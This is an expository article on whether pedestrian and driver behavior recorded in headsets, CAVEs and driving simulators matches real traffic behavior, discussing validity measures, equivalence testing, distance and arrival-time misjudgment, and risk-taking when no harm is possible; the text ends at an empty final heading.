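# Can Behavior Recorded in Virtual Environments Stand In for Real Human Conduct?

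## Virtual behavior as a substitute, and how a match is tested

A virtual environment is a computer-generated scene that responds to a person's movements or controls. *Driving Simulator Validation Studies* (Blana, 1996), a review of attempts to check simulators against real roads, reports that militaries trained personnel on the first driving simulators during the Second World War and that researchers began using them in the early 1960s to study how people drive. Pedestrian simulators came later and multiplied once cheap headsets reached consumers in the 2010s. Researchers and companies now record how people cross streets, drive and respond to danger in virtual scenes, and use the recordings as evidence of how people behave in real traffic. The value of that evidence depends on how closely virtual behavior matches real behavior, and on what the evidence is used for.

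*Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) used virtual behavior as a substitute for real street crossing. It examined whether external displays (eHMIs), the lights or text on the outside of an automated vehicle that signal what it is about to do, distract or mislead pedestrians. In the experiment, 45 people aged 20 to 28 wore headsets and stood at the edge of a virtual street with several lanes. As automated cars approached, each participant decided when to go and used a controller to cross. The researchers logged each crossing and where the participant looked, and also gave out questionnaires. The recorded crossings were hand movements by young adults, 31 of them men, whom no car could hit, but the study's conclusion is about people stepping into real traffic.

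Road engineers, like display designers, use recordings of virtual behavior. Blana describes a 1990 study in which Riemersma and colleagues used a Daimler-Benz simulator to evaluate traffic calming at the entrance to a Dutch village. Programmers need such recordings for models that produce or predict human actions. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) draws on a virtual reality study to predict where people will walk around automated shuttles. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a software pedestrian that learned to cross in a simulator, and whose behavior the researchers then checked against findings on human crossing. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) used a similar artificial pedestrian to test Autoware, an open-source automated driving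 system. Results from such tests can become part of the case for allowing a vehicle on public roads, in which case the person who approves it relies partly on evidence several steps removed from real pedestrians.

### Five ways to record a road user

A head-mounted display (HMD) shows a virtual scene to each eye and follows the head's movements. The headset used in *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) gives each eye 2448 by 2448 pixels and refreshes the picture 90 times a second. The experimenter chooses every vehicle's speed, every gap and the weather, and can repeat them exactly. Wearers can't see their own bodies unless a programmer draws them, and often they can't walk through the scene. One early consumer headset tracked an area of 2.4 by 2.4 meters. Maruhn (2022) notes in *Revisiting Street Crossing Simulators*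 that this is too small for crossing even a single lane. Later systems cover up to 10 by 10 meters, but participants in the truck study still moved by using a handheld controller.

A CAVE is a room or corridor of large screens on which a computer redraws the scene to match the viewer's position. People in it can see their own legs and, if there is space, walk. The largest walking area that Maruhn knows of, at the University of Leeds, is 4 by 9 meters. Many CAVEs lack a screen overhead or behind the viewer, and all are expensive.

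Driving simulators put the driver in a mock vehicle with real controls and a simulated road, on a fixed or a moving base. Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2015), in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance*, describe an elaborate one at Daimler, with a full-size car mock-up inside a dome that tilts on six actuators and slides along a 12.5-meter rail. Even there, limited space meant that the simulator reproduced only 70 or 30 percent of the sideways motion, depending on which way the car faced, and about 20 percent of the motion from braking and accelerating.

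On a test track, a closed physical site, real vehicles approach real people, so the sizes, sounds and forces are real, and the experimenter still controls much of what happens. These experiments are slow and expensive, and safety rules change the task. Maruhn reports that in most experiments with real vehicles, participants press a button or take a step toward the curb when they would have started crossing, instead of actually crossing.

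Naturalistic data come from people on ordinary trips, with no task from an experimenter, as when cameras film a crossing from above. This is the conduct researchers want to understand, but the observer can't control the traffic. An event of interest may happen only once a month, and people's responses to vehicles that haven't been built yet can't be observed at all.

### The real side is often staged too

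To test whether virtual behavior matches real behavior, researchers need a real-world benchmark, which they usually get from another experiment. Blana compared twelve driving simulator studies from the 1980s and 1990s. For the real-world comparison, most had used an instrumented car on a road or test track, and only one, the Dutch village study, had used ordinary road users. Even that comparison was uneven, because the drivers in the simulator were German. In the on-road part of the Daimler study, a professional driving instructor sat beside the driver and an experimenter sat in the back. In Staplin's 1995 study of how people judge the last safe moment to turn across oncoming traffic, the "real road" participants sat in the passenger seat and pressed a button.

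Blana thought that data from an instrumented car on a test track lie much closer to simulator data than to the behavior of genuine road users. One can write the problem as a sum:

virtual − everyday = (virtual − staged real) + (staged real − everyday)

Most validation studies compare driving in a simulator with driving in an instrumented car. In 1996 Blana knew of no study that had compared driving in an instrumented car with everyday, unobserved driving. If people drive more carefully whenever a researcher is watching, results from the simulator and the instrumented car can match perfectly and still not reflect how people normally drive.

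*Comparing the route-choice behavior of pedestrians around obstacles* (2019) compared a deliberately abstract virtual task with observations of real pedestrians choosing a way around an obstacle, to see whether the same effects appeared in both. Such comparisons are feasible when the real task is safe, but crossings with several road users at once are harder to stage. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) focused on participants' ratings of how similar their virtual and real crossings were, because a real set-up would be complex and possibly hazardous. These ratings are weaker evidence than a measured comparison, because a person can find a scene convincing and still act differently in it. Virtual data therefore tend to be harder to check in the situations where researchers have the most reason to use them.

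### Fidelity and the kinds of validity

Fidelity is how closely the equipment and scene reproduce the physical situation. Improving it does not automatically make people behave more realistically. Klüver and colleagues cite experiments in which a simulator did better on driving performance or perceived realism when it reproduced 60 to 70 percent of the sideways motion than when it reproduced all of it. Blana found about the same agreement with driving on real roads in five early studies with crude graphics as in twelve later ones with far better equipment.

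The usual vocabulary for comparing virtual and real behavior goes back to Blaauw (1982), *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*. Blaauw had beginners and experienced drivers hold their speed and their lane on a straight road, both in a fixed-base simulator at a Dutch research institute and in an instrumented car. Speed control showed absolute validity, meaning that the virtual and real measurements had about the same numerical values. Lane keeping did not, because the car's sideways position varied more in the simulator, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 29 to 32 centimeters, compared with 17 to 19 on the road. Blaauw attributed this to the missing sensation of sideways movement. But experienced drivers were steadier than beginners in both places, which is an example of relative validity. This means that a change in conditions,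 or here in drivers, has an effect of the same direction or relative size in both settings, even if the values differ. Blana mentions an earlier study, by Wheaton and colleagues in 1966, with low absolute and high relative correspondence.

Suppose researchers measure how long a gap between two cars pedestrians require, on average, before they will cross, both on a dry day and in rain.

| | Dry | Rain | Effect of rain |
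|---|---|---|---|
| Real street | 5.0 s | 6.0 s | +1.0 s |
| Simulator A | 4.0 s | 5.0 s | +1.0 s |
| Simulator B | 4.0 s | 4.4 s | +0.4 s |

Simulator A has relative validity but not absolute validity. A road authority can use it to find out how much more cautious people become in rain. An engineer who programs a car to expect pedestrians to cross whenever they have 4 seconds will be wrong about many of them. Klüver and colleagues similarly say that relative validity is usually enough for experiments that compare conditions, but that setting the threshold at which a driver assistance system intervenes requires absolute values.

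Simulator B is a harder case because researchers disagree about what relative validity requires. It meets Blaauw's original definition, which requires the same order and direction of differences, but not the standard of Klüver and colleagues, who require the differences to be numerically equal. Two papers can therefore both report relative validity while using different standards.

Neither kind guarantees anything about individuals. Four people might require traffic gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds on a real street, and 6, 5, 4 and 3 seconds, in the same order, in a headset. The average is 4.5 seconds in both settings and the spread is the same, but the person who accepts the shortest gap on the street requires the longest one in the headset. The headset therefore lacks predictive validity, which holds when people's virtual scores predict how those same people later behave in the real world.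 A planner who cares about the crowd could still use this headset, but an examiner trying to identify risky pedestrians would select the most cautious ones.

### The behavioral gap

The difference between virtual and real conduct has a name of its own, the behavioral gap (no relation to the gap between two cars). For a given set of conditions *c*, it is the mean virtual outcome minus the mean real outcome under those same conditions:

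G(*c*) = mean virtual outcome(*c*) − mean real outcome(*c*)

In the table, simulator A has a behavioral gap (G) of −1.0 second both on a dry day and in rain, while simulator B has a gap of −1.0 second when dry and −1.6 seconds in rain. Both kinds of validity can be defined in terms of G. Absolute validity means that G is close to zero in every condition of interest. Strict relative validity means that G is the same in all of those conditions, because the virtual effect of rain minus the real effect of rain equals G(rain) − G(dry).

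There is good reason to expect G to vary with the situation, because each thing a simulator lacks matters only where behavior depends on it. A blurred screen, for example, affects someone reading a distant sign far more than someone looking at a truck ten meters away. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (Himmels, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that compared three display types in one simulator. Drivers' behavior differed with the display when they approached a speed limit sign, but showed no significant difference at a stop sign. The absence of physical danger, or a weak sense of presence (the feeling of being in the virtual place), could likewise affect behavior at a tight crossing more than at an easy one.

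Research on real streets also suggests that the gap between virtual and real behavior depends on the conditions tested. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) describes a crosswalk experiment at Alcalá in Spain. When the car's external display was off, people watched the car for longer before crossing in the virtual version than in the real one. The difference was smaller when the display was on. A researcher who had tested only with the display on would therefore have underestimated the gap for ordinary cars, which have no such display. Calibration, which uses some real data to correct virtual data, may need more than a single number to add or subtract.

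### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

Researchers estimate G from samples, so they need a way to decide whether it is small. They usually use a significance test, which gives the probability that, if there were no true difference, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that probability exceeds 5 percent, the difference counts as non-significant, and many researchers then call the simulator valid. In *Establishing driving simulator validity*, Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024) searched the literature systematically and found this reasoning in most of the studies they included.

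The trouble is that a small experiment can easily miss a large difference. Take 30 people who cross a virtual street and 30 others who cross a real one, and suppose that the moment at which they set off has a standard deviation of 1 second in each group. The 95 percent interval on the difference between the two averages is then about

± 1.96 × √(1²/30 + 1²/30) ≈ ± 0.5 s

A car at 50 km/h covers 7 meters in half a second. Suppose the virtual group sets off 0.3 seconds later on average than the real group, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to +0.8 seconds. The difference is "not significant" because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a delay of 0.8 seconds, in which the car would travel 11 meters. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the two groups behave alike.

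Worse, this method is more likely to judge a simulator valid when the experiment has fewer participants. Blana's twelve studies used 20 people on average, and one used seven. With 20 people in each group, the interval widens to about ±0.6 seconds. With 3,000, it shrinks to ±0.05 seconds, and a difference of 0.06 seconds, less than a meter of travel, would count as a failure.

### Testing for equivalence

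Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, researchers set a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for their purpose. The test assumes that the true difference lies outside this margin unless the data show otherwise. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is above the margin's lower bound and the other to show that it is below the upper bound. With each test at the 5 percent level, this amounts to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. *Two One-Sided Tests Equivalence Testing*, an online guide, notes that drug regulators already require such evidence in bioequivalence trials.

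With a margin of half a second, the two groups of 30 pass this test only if their observed averages are within 0.07 seconds of each other, because the 90 percent interval around the difference is about ±0.43 seconds. Even if the true averages were identical, an experiment of this size would pass only about one time in five. An 80 percent chance of passing requires roughly 70 people per group, or about 270 per group if the margin is a quarter of a second. Both numbers are well above what most simulator laboratories recruit.

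Testing the same people in both settings helps because each person serves as their own comparison. If virtual and real measurements correlate at 0.6, testing 30 people gives an interval of about ±0.28 seconds instead of ±0.43. Cribbie, at York University, examined equivalence tests for such paired data and found that the two one-sided procedures controlled false positives better and detected true equivalence more often than a standardized alternative.

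Testing the same drivers in both settings can introduce an order effect, as in Blaauw's speed data, which Blana reproduces. Drivers who started in the car averaged 104.1 km/h there and 109.8 km/h in the simulator. Those who started in the simulator averaged 101.2 km/h there and 107.0 km/h in the car. Both groups drove nearly 6 km/h faster in the second setting. The average speeds in the two settings agree to within 0.1 km/h when both orders are combined, but a study that used only one order would have found a sizable gap, in a direction that depended on the order.

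There is no formula for choosing the margin. Blana complained in 1996 that researchers claimed absolute validity without stating the threshold they had used, which made the claim arbitrary. Himmels, Parduzi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity*, still found no agreement on when a simulator should count as valid. The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes criteria for what a flight simulator has to reproduce for each use, but driving research has no such standard, so each team has to defend its own margin. An error of half a second may be acceptable for choosing between two crossing layouts, but an error of 7 meters, more than the length of a car, is probably too large for software that decides when a car must brake.

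## How virtual scenes change judgments of distance, speed and time

A pedestrian who sets off half a second late may have misjudged how far away the car was, or how soon it would arrive, before deciding to cross. A virtual scene supplies only part of the information that people normally use for such judgments. Only some of the missing information matters much at the distance of an approaching car.

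### What reaches the eyes, ears and balance organs

Most headsets show each eye a slightly different picture, which produces stereoscopic depth. Renner, Velichkovsky and Helmert (2013), in *The perception of egocentric distances in Virtual Environments*, reviewed 78 articles and found contradictory results on stereo pictures, which they attributed to the distances tested. Stereo helped people judge nearby objects but not distant ones. Leaving out stereo should therefore cause more trouble for someone reaching for a cup than for someone watching a car 40 meters away.

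A headset's lenses fix the distance at which the eyes must focus, usually a meter or two, while the eyes still turn inward or outward to aim at the virtual object. *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality* (Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues, 2025) treats this conflict as vital to explaining why people misjudge virtual distances. This explanation seems doubtful for traffic. According to *Perceiving distance in virtual reality* (Creem-Regehr, Stefanucci and Bodenheimer, 2022), people get little information about distance from focus or from the aim of their eyes beyond two or three meters. And in the experiment reported in *Measuring eye vergence angle in extended reality* (2025), people's eyes overshot virtual targets by only 5 percent, even though their spoken estimates of depth fell 27 percent short of those for real targets.

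The restricted field of view is harder to dismiss. People see roughly 200 degrees from side to side. In *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, Postuma, de Haan and colleagues (2025) studied people who had lost part of their visual field, using a headset that covers about 90 degrees across and 80 degrees up and down. Wearers of such a headset can't see the ground near their feet, which helps in judging distance, or the scenery moving past at the edges, which helps in judging speed. The headset also has fewer than 20 pixels per degree of view, while good eyesight can resolve about 60, so small changes in the size of a distant car are blurred.

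Frame rate and delay cause only small errors for a viewer who is standing still. At 90 pictures a second, a car traveling at 50 km/h jumps 15 centimeters between pictures. If each picture reaches the eyes 80 milliseconds late, the simulated car is 1.1 meters ahead of where the viewer sees it. Both errors are small compared with a 40-meter gap. Delay does more harm when the viewer moves. If someone turns their head at 100 degrees a second, the scene trails by 8 degrees, and a driver who corrects the steering is responding to where the vehicle was 80 milliseconds earlier.

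Virtual scenes often have no sound, as was the case with the virtual street that Postuma and colleagues used. They also often lack the physical sensation of acceleration. The inner ear's balance organs detect acceleration and tilt but not steady speed, so a fixed-base simulator is closest to real driving on a straight road at constant speed and furthest from it during braking and cornering.

### Distance compression

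People in headsets usually judge objects to be nearer than the programmer placed them, an error known as distance compression. Researchers often measure it with blind walking, in which a person looks at a target and then walks without vision to where they think it is. In the real world, people do this with no systematic error up to about 25 meters. Researchers may also ask for a verbal estimate in meters or feet, but these estimates tend to be too short in the real world too, so they need a comparison with estimates made there.

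Renner and colleagues calculated that people judged virtual distances to be 74 percent of their true size on average. At that rate, someone trying to walk to an object 10 meters away would stop after about 7.4 meters. Only 30 of the 78 articles they reviewed gave a percentage, and the results varied with the method. The average was 73 percent for blind walking (walking to a remembered target without seeing it) and 70 percent for verbal estimates, but 48 percent when people set off at an angle and then turned toward the remembered target. People underestimated distances about as much with large screens as with headsets.

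Newer headsets have reduced the error but not removed it. *Distance Perception in Virtual Reality* (Kelly, 2023) is a meta-analysis of results from many headsets, and Creem-Regehr and colleagues give its average for the newest ones as about 82 percent. A later meta-analysis, *On the strengths and weaknesses of virtual reality in distance estimation* (Doğan, Kurpinar and Çevik, 2026), covers 77 results from 29 studies published from 2014 to 2024 and still found that people judge distances less accurately in virtual reality than in the real world.

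Averages across laboratories mix different rooms and methods, so a direct comparison is useful. In *Distance Perception in the Oculus Quest and Oculus Quest 2*, Kelly, Doty and colleagues (2022) compared distance judgments in a real room with judgments in a virtual copy of it, viewed through two consumer headsets.

| | Real room | Quest | Quest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal estimate | 94% | 82% | 75% |
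| Blind walking | 88% | 68% | 70% |

Blind walking in these headsets was no more accurate than Renner and colleagues' average for much older equipment. But people also stopped short in the real room, and they walked 13 to 23 percent less far in the headsets than they did there. The newer headset was not clearly better than the older one.

Most of this research covers distances up to about 30 meters, but pedestrians often have to judge cars farther away. Bailenson and colleagues report that underestimation increases with distance, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear at 40 or 50 meters.

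### What causes the compression

One way to judge distance on flat ground is from the angle between the horizon and the point where an object touches the ground. If the eyes are at height *h* and the angle is θ, the distance is

d = h / tan θ

If a viewer's eyes are 1.6 meters above the ground, an object on the ground 10 meters away lies 9.1 degrees below the horizon. A viewer who perceives that angle as 11 degrees will judge the object to be 8.2 meters away, 82 percent of the true distance. At 40 meters the angle is only 2.3 degrees, and an error of half a degree shortens the perceived distance by the same proportion. Small errors in sensing the tilt of the head or the position of the horizon could account for much of the underestimation of distance in virtual scenes, and a heavy headset might cause such errors.

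The evidence on weight is mixed. Doğan and colleagues found that a headset's weight was the significant factor in their meta-analysis. However, new headsets tend to be lighter and sharper, with a wider view, so it is hard to credit the improvement to any one of these changes. Renner and colleagues describe two experiments in which people judged distances in real surroundings. A mock headset with the weight and restricted view of a real one made people underestimate distances, though by less than is usual in virtual scenes. A headband with the same weight but no restriction on the view had no significant effect. Creem-Regehr and colleagues cite an experiment in which tilting the entire virtual world by 5.7 degrees did not change how far people walked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people misread the tilt of their own heads.

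There is more evidence that field of view affects distance judgments. In one experiment that Renner and colleagues cite, people judged distances better with a 150-degree diagonal field of view than with a 60-degree one. In work described by Creem-Regehr and colleagues, Masnadi and colleagues varied the view within a single headset. Widening it horizontally from 45 to 110 and 165 degrees improved accuracy, but changing the vertical view between 35 and 110 degrees had no clear effect. In *Distance Perception with a Video See-Through Head-Mounted Display*, Pfeil, Masnadi and colleagues (2021) found that people underestimated distances even when the headset's cameras showed them their real surroundings, so unrealistic computer graphics can't be the cause in that case. The researchers traced part of the underestimation to the narrower view.

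Better graphics have done little to improve distance judgments. Thompson and colleagues showed people a place as panoramic photographs, as a simple textured model and as a wireframe drawing. People judged distances at about half their true length in all three versions, and at nearly their full length in the real place. In a later experiment by Kunz and colleagues, a high-quality virtual room improved verbal estimates but did not change blind walking. A researcher who collected only verbal estimates would have concluded that the better graphics worked.

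What people do before a test can affect their judgments more than the image does. Kelly and Cherep found that walking around a virtual scene in the HTC Vive, a consumer headset, made blind walking and size judgments more accurate but did not affect verbal estimates. Maruhn found that natural walking can improve distance perception compared with standing still. Participants who cross using a handheld controller get no such practice. Seeing the real place before its virtual copy also helps, so the order of testing can change perception as well as willingness to take risks.

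### Judging when a car will arrive

A pedestrian needs to know how soon the car will arrive, and distance alone does not determine that. Time to arrival is distance divided by speed:

T = d / v

In principle, people can judge how long an approaching car will take to arrive without knowing its distance or speed. A car of width *w* at distance *d* fills a visual angle of about *w*/*d*. As the car approaches, the angle grows, slowly at first and then faster. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives *d*/*v*, the time to arrival at constant speed *v*. Psychologists call this ratio tau.

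Suppose a car 1.8 meters wide is 4 seconds away. At 30 km/h it is 33 meters away, fills 3.1 degrees of a pedestrian's view and grows by about 0.8 degrees a second. At 50 km/h it is 56 meters away, fills 1.9 degrees and grows by about 0.5 degrees a second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives about 4 seconds at both speeds. In a headset like the one Postuma and colleagues used, the faster car would be about 30 pixels wide and would widen by roughly 8 pixels a second. Software can smooth the edges, but the pedestrian still has to judge the time from a faint signal.

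People can judge arrival times from a desktop monitor. Seward, Ashmead and Bodenheimer, in *Discrimination and Estimation of Time-to-Contact for Approaching Traffic Using a Desktop Environment*, showed eight students pairs of two-second videos of an approaching car. The students said which car would arrive first, and the researchers varied the speeds so that the students could not rely on the car's size alone. Around an arrival time of 4 seconds, the students could detect a difference of about half a second. At 10 seconds, they needed a difference of 1.8 seconds. When they instead pressed a key when they expected the car to arrive, their estimates averaged 4.3 seconds for an actual time of 4, 7.5 for 7 and 11.5 for 10.

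When people can't easily see how fast an approaching object's image is growing, they may judge its arrival time by its size or distance instead. Oberfeld, Wessels and Büttner (2022), in *Overestimated time-to-collision for quiet vehicles*, describe a well-established size-arrival effect, in which people expect an object that looks smaller to arrive later than a larger-looking one with the same arrival time. Some experiments with real moving objects found a weaker effect. In traffic, if two cars will arrive at the same time, the faster one looks smaller because it is farther away, so it seems to leave more time than it does.

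To see where this leads, take a pedestrian who ignores speed and accepts any gap longer than 40 meters.

| Car's speed | Length of a 4 s gap | Decision | Time left by a 40 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 33 m | Reject | 4.8 s |
| 50 km/h | 56 m | Accept | 2.9 s |

Both gaps last 4 seconds, yet the pedestrian accepts only the one in front of the faster car. At 50 km/h, the rule also permits a gap of 2.9 seconds. Crossing a 3.5-meter lane at a normal walking pace takes about 2.5 seconds.

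Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, found that 30 people relied on arrival time when they faced a real car but seemed to rely on distance in a headset. DFG's *Cross-Platform Validation of Pedestrian Simulators*, a summary of a German research project, reports that people using a headset and people in a CAVE both responded more to the speed of cars than people on a test track did. The gaps were equal in seconds, so someone who judged only by time would not have responded to speed.

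Distance compression does not explain why Feldstein and Dyszak's participants accepted shorter arrival times in the headset than on the real road. If a headset shrinks every distance to 82 percent, it also shrinks the distance the car covers each second to 82 percent, so the arrival time stays the same. For the pedestrian with the 40-meter rule, compression adds caution, because a car has to be 49 meters away before it looks 40 meters away. At 50 km/h, that leaves 3.5 seconds instead of 2.9. Postuma and colleagues suggest difficulty in seeing the speed of virtual cars as a reason for unsafe choices, and that explanation fits Feldstein and Dyszak's result better.

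How long a car stays in view also affects judgments of when it will arrive. In the two experiments in *How do adverse weather conditions affect pedestrians‘ time-to-collision judgments?*, with 20 and 19 participants, virtual fog had no significant effect on estimates of arrival time. But when cars appeared only within 41 meters, people thought they would take significantly longer to arrive. A simulated street where cars appear late, from around a corner or at the software's maximum drawing distance, could therefore encourage risky crossings even if the picture is sharp.

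### Engine sound and acceleration

Oberfeld and colleagues tested the effect of loudness by itself. They recorded a gasoline car and an electric car on a test track with microphones on the bodywork, then played the recordings through an array of loudspeakers so that the sound moved with the virtual car. The 28 participants saw or heard a car approach at 10, 30 or 50 km/h for three seconds before it vanished, and pulled a trigger when they thought it would have reached them. In half the trials, the researchers raised the sound by 10 decibels, roughly doubling the perceived loudness.

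Participants expected louder cars to arrive sooner. The effect was strongest when they could only hear the car, but it remained when they could also see it. When the researchers matched the electric and gasoline cars for loudness, the type of engine made almost no difference. People in a virtual scene with the sound turned down should therefore overestimate arrival times. The reduction in volume need not be unusual, since at 10 km/h the electric car was about 10 decibels quieter than the gasoline one.

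Sound matters more when a car speeds up. Wessels and Oberfeld (2024), in *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians’ visual time-to-collision estimation*, explain that people mostly judge an accelerating object as if it kept its present speed. A car 20 meters away at 18 km/h would arrive in 4 seconds at constant speed, but in 2.6 seconds if it accelerated by 2 meters per second every second. Practice with feedback did not correct the error in the experiment reported in *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration* (2023).

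Vehicle sound helps people estimate when an accelerating car will reach them. *Auditory Information Improves Time-to-collision Estimation for Accelerating Vehicles* (Wessels, Zähme and Oberfeld, 2022) found this improvement among 25 participants. *Audiovisual time-to-collision estimation* (Wessels, 2022) found that the sound of a combustion engine greatly reduced overestimation of the time to collision, while an electric car's artificial warning sound reduced it only somewhat. *Pedestrians’ time-to-collision estimation and road crossing judgments* (Oberfeld-Twistel, Huisman and Wessels, 2023) found that judgments about whether to cross also differed between electric and conventional cars. A silent simulator is therefore likely to make people look worse at dealing with accelerating gasoline cars than they are.

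### Sensing one's own speed

Drivers can read their speed from a dial, but they also sense it from the way the scene streams past. A patch of road at an angle θ below the horizon slides downward at a rate of

(v / h) × sin² θ

where *v* is the driver's speed and *h* is the height of the eyes above the road. The moving picture therefore reveals speed only in relation to eye height. Suppose that a driver's eyes are normally 1.2 meters above the road, but a programmer sets the virtual viewpoint at 1.5 meters. At 50 km/h the road will stream past as it normally does at 40. A driver who goes by the scene will feel too slow and may speed up.

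A narrow screen should have a similar effect, because it cuts off the roadside objects that sweep past fastest. A sparse landscape gives the driver fewer visual cues to begin with. Researchers have not settled how much these details matter. Bansal, McManus and Harris (2026), in *How the characteristics of a virtual environment affects the perception*, note that studies of how far people think they have traveled have varied greatly in both their scenes and their results. The link between vision and movement also adapts quickly. Creem-Regehr and colleagues describe experiments in which people walked while the virtual scene moved faster or slower than their legs did. Afterward, the distance they walked without vision in the real world had changed. A practice drive may therefore change how drivers judge their movement, as well as familiarize them with the pedals.

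Drivers who cannot feel acceleration have to detect a change in speed or direction from the picture, once the movement is large enough to see. This should lead to late corrections, more wandering within the lane and poorly judged braking. Blaauw's results fit this expectation, since lane keeping was worse in the simulator but speed control was not.

### Features that change ratings and features that change behavior

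Some improvements make a scene more convincing without making people's judgments more accurate. Redrawing the scene as the viewer's head moves increases the sense of being there, but Renner and colleagues found no evidence that seeing near and far objects shift relative to each other improves distance perception. Bailenson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which better tracking of users' movements had small to medium effects on how users experienced virtual reality.

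A virtual body can change how people judge distances and which gaps in traffic they accept. Creem-Regehr and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged distances more accurately when their virtual body moved with them than when it stayed still. Maruhn found that pedestrians accepted smaller gaps between vehicles when they could see a virtual body than when they could not. Adding a virtual body to make a simulation more realistic may therefore lead participants to take more risks when crossing. Participants' ratings are a poor guide to whether such a change is an improvement. In another of Maruhn's experiments, participants using a cheap cardboard viewer at home rated their behavior as more realistic than participants in the laboratory did, but neither setup achieved absolute validity.

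## How people treat risk when they cannot be hurt

A pedestrian who judges an approaching car's distance and speed correctly may still cross differently in a headset, because the car can't hurt them. Schneider, Ratter and Bengler, in *Pedestrian Behavior in Virtual Reality*, describe the decision to cross as a trade-off between saving time and avoiding injury. In its simplest form, a person crosses when

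p × H < W

where *p* is the chance of being hit, *H* is how bad that would be, and *W* is the cost of waiting for a longer gap. Errors in judging distance and speed change *p*. The absence of physical danger removes most of *H*. Someone who cared only about injury would walk into virtual traffic without looking, but participants in crossing experiments usually wait for a gap, so something else must hold them back.

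### Chance, fear, arousal and action

Researchers use "risk perception" to mean several different things. It can mean the estimated chance of harm, such as a pedestrian's guess at how likely a car is to arrive before they finish crossing. It can also mean felt fear, which researchers measure by asking for a rating. Some use it for bodily arousal, such as a faster heartbeat or sweat that makes the skin conduct electricity better. Others infer it from the risks a person takes, such as stepping into a 3-second gap in traffic. In a headset, even the estimated chance of harm is ambiguous, because a participant can expect the virtual car to hit them while knowing that it won't injure them.

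Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, studied all of these except arousal, because their skin sensor broke after 53 people. Their 159 participants rode a virtual elevator to a plank several hundred feet up, had 20 seconds to do whatever they liked, and repeated this 15 times. A real plank, 17.5 centimeters wide and 1 centimeter thick, lay on the laboratory floor beneath the virtual one. The sight of the drop stopped nearly everyone at first. Only 8 of the 159 walked to the end on the first trial, compared with 29 of 30 other people who did the task with the virtual plank at ground level.

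Just under half of the participants at the virtual height stepped off the plank into the air at least once, which people do not do out of curiosity on a real tower. Their ratings suggest a mixture of fear and fun, with anxiety averaging 3.1 and excitement 5.0 on scales from 0 to 10. People who said they were more afraid of heights walked less far, but this accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation between participants. Because this relationship is between virtual behavior and a questionnaire answer, it also doesn't show how far the same people would walk on a real plank at that height.

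### What heart rate and skin conductance show

The best evidence that bodies respond to virtual danger as they do to real danger is *The reality of virtual reality* (Schöne, Kisker and colleagues, 2023), a study in which 25 people rode 33 meters up in the basket of a fire truck. Another 24 saw a stereoscopic video of the ride in a headset, and 25 watched it on a large flat screen. Both video groups stood in a replica of the basket with an unsteady floor and artificial wind. Brain activity associated with alertness and anxiety, as well as heart rate variability, was mostly indistinguishable between the real ride and the headset, but both differed from the flat screen. Brain activity associated with touch differed across all three.

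The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, too few to prove equivalence. The participants also had no decision to make, because the basket went up and came down whatever they did. The experiment supports using headsets to study arousal at a height, but it does not test whether people take the same risks in a headset as they do in real life.

Results from other experiments on virtual heights conflict even on arousal. *The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress* lists studies in which heart rate rose, stayed the same or fell, and others in which skin conductance rose or did not change. People swayed less in one study and more in several others.

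Wearing virtual reality equipment can itself be stressful. *Effects of virtual reality high heights exposure during beam-walking on physiological stress* compared people walking on a beam in three conditions: a low beam with an unaltered view, a low virtual beam and a high virtual beam.

| | Unaltered view, low | Virtual, low | Virtual, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 92.0 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
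| Skin conductance responses per minute | 8.2 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| Failures on the beam per minute | 7.1 | 26.1 | 24.8 |

Switching to the virtual view raised all three measures, but adding height did not raise any of them significantly. A researcher who compared only the first and last columns could have mistaken the strain of balancing in a headset for fear of heights. The variability of heart rate increased with height, from 7.0 to 8.3 beats per minute, and the study treated this increase as a sign of stress. But Schöne and colleagues, who measured variability in the time between heartbeats, describe high variability as a sign of relaxation.

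Arousal can also outlast fear. In *Causal Interactive Links Between Presence and Fear in Virtual Reality Height Exposure* (Gromer, Reinke and colleagues, 2019), 49 people who were somewhat afraid of heights went from a virtual forest to the edge of a 30-meter canyon and back. Their fear ratings, skin conductance and heart rate all rose at the canyon. Back in the forest, they reported little fear and their skin conductance had fallen, but their heart rate was still elevated.

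Virtual traffic causes arousal as well. Nazemi, Rababah and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring*, recorded the skin conductance of 171 people as they crossed a virtual copy of a street in Toronto. Their stress was higher on the road than on the sidewalk, and lower when the road had a median where they could stop. Participants aged 18 to 24 were calmer than those aged 55 to 65. These plausible effects suggest that people's bodies distinguish between safer and more dangerous places in a virtual street. But momentary stress doesn't reveal which gap in traffic a person will accept, because a frightened pedestrian may wait longer or hurry.

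### Why people respond to events they know are unreal

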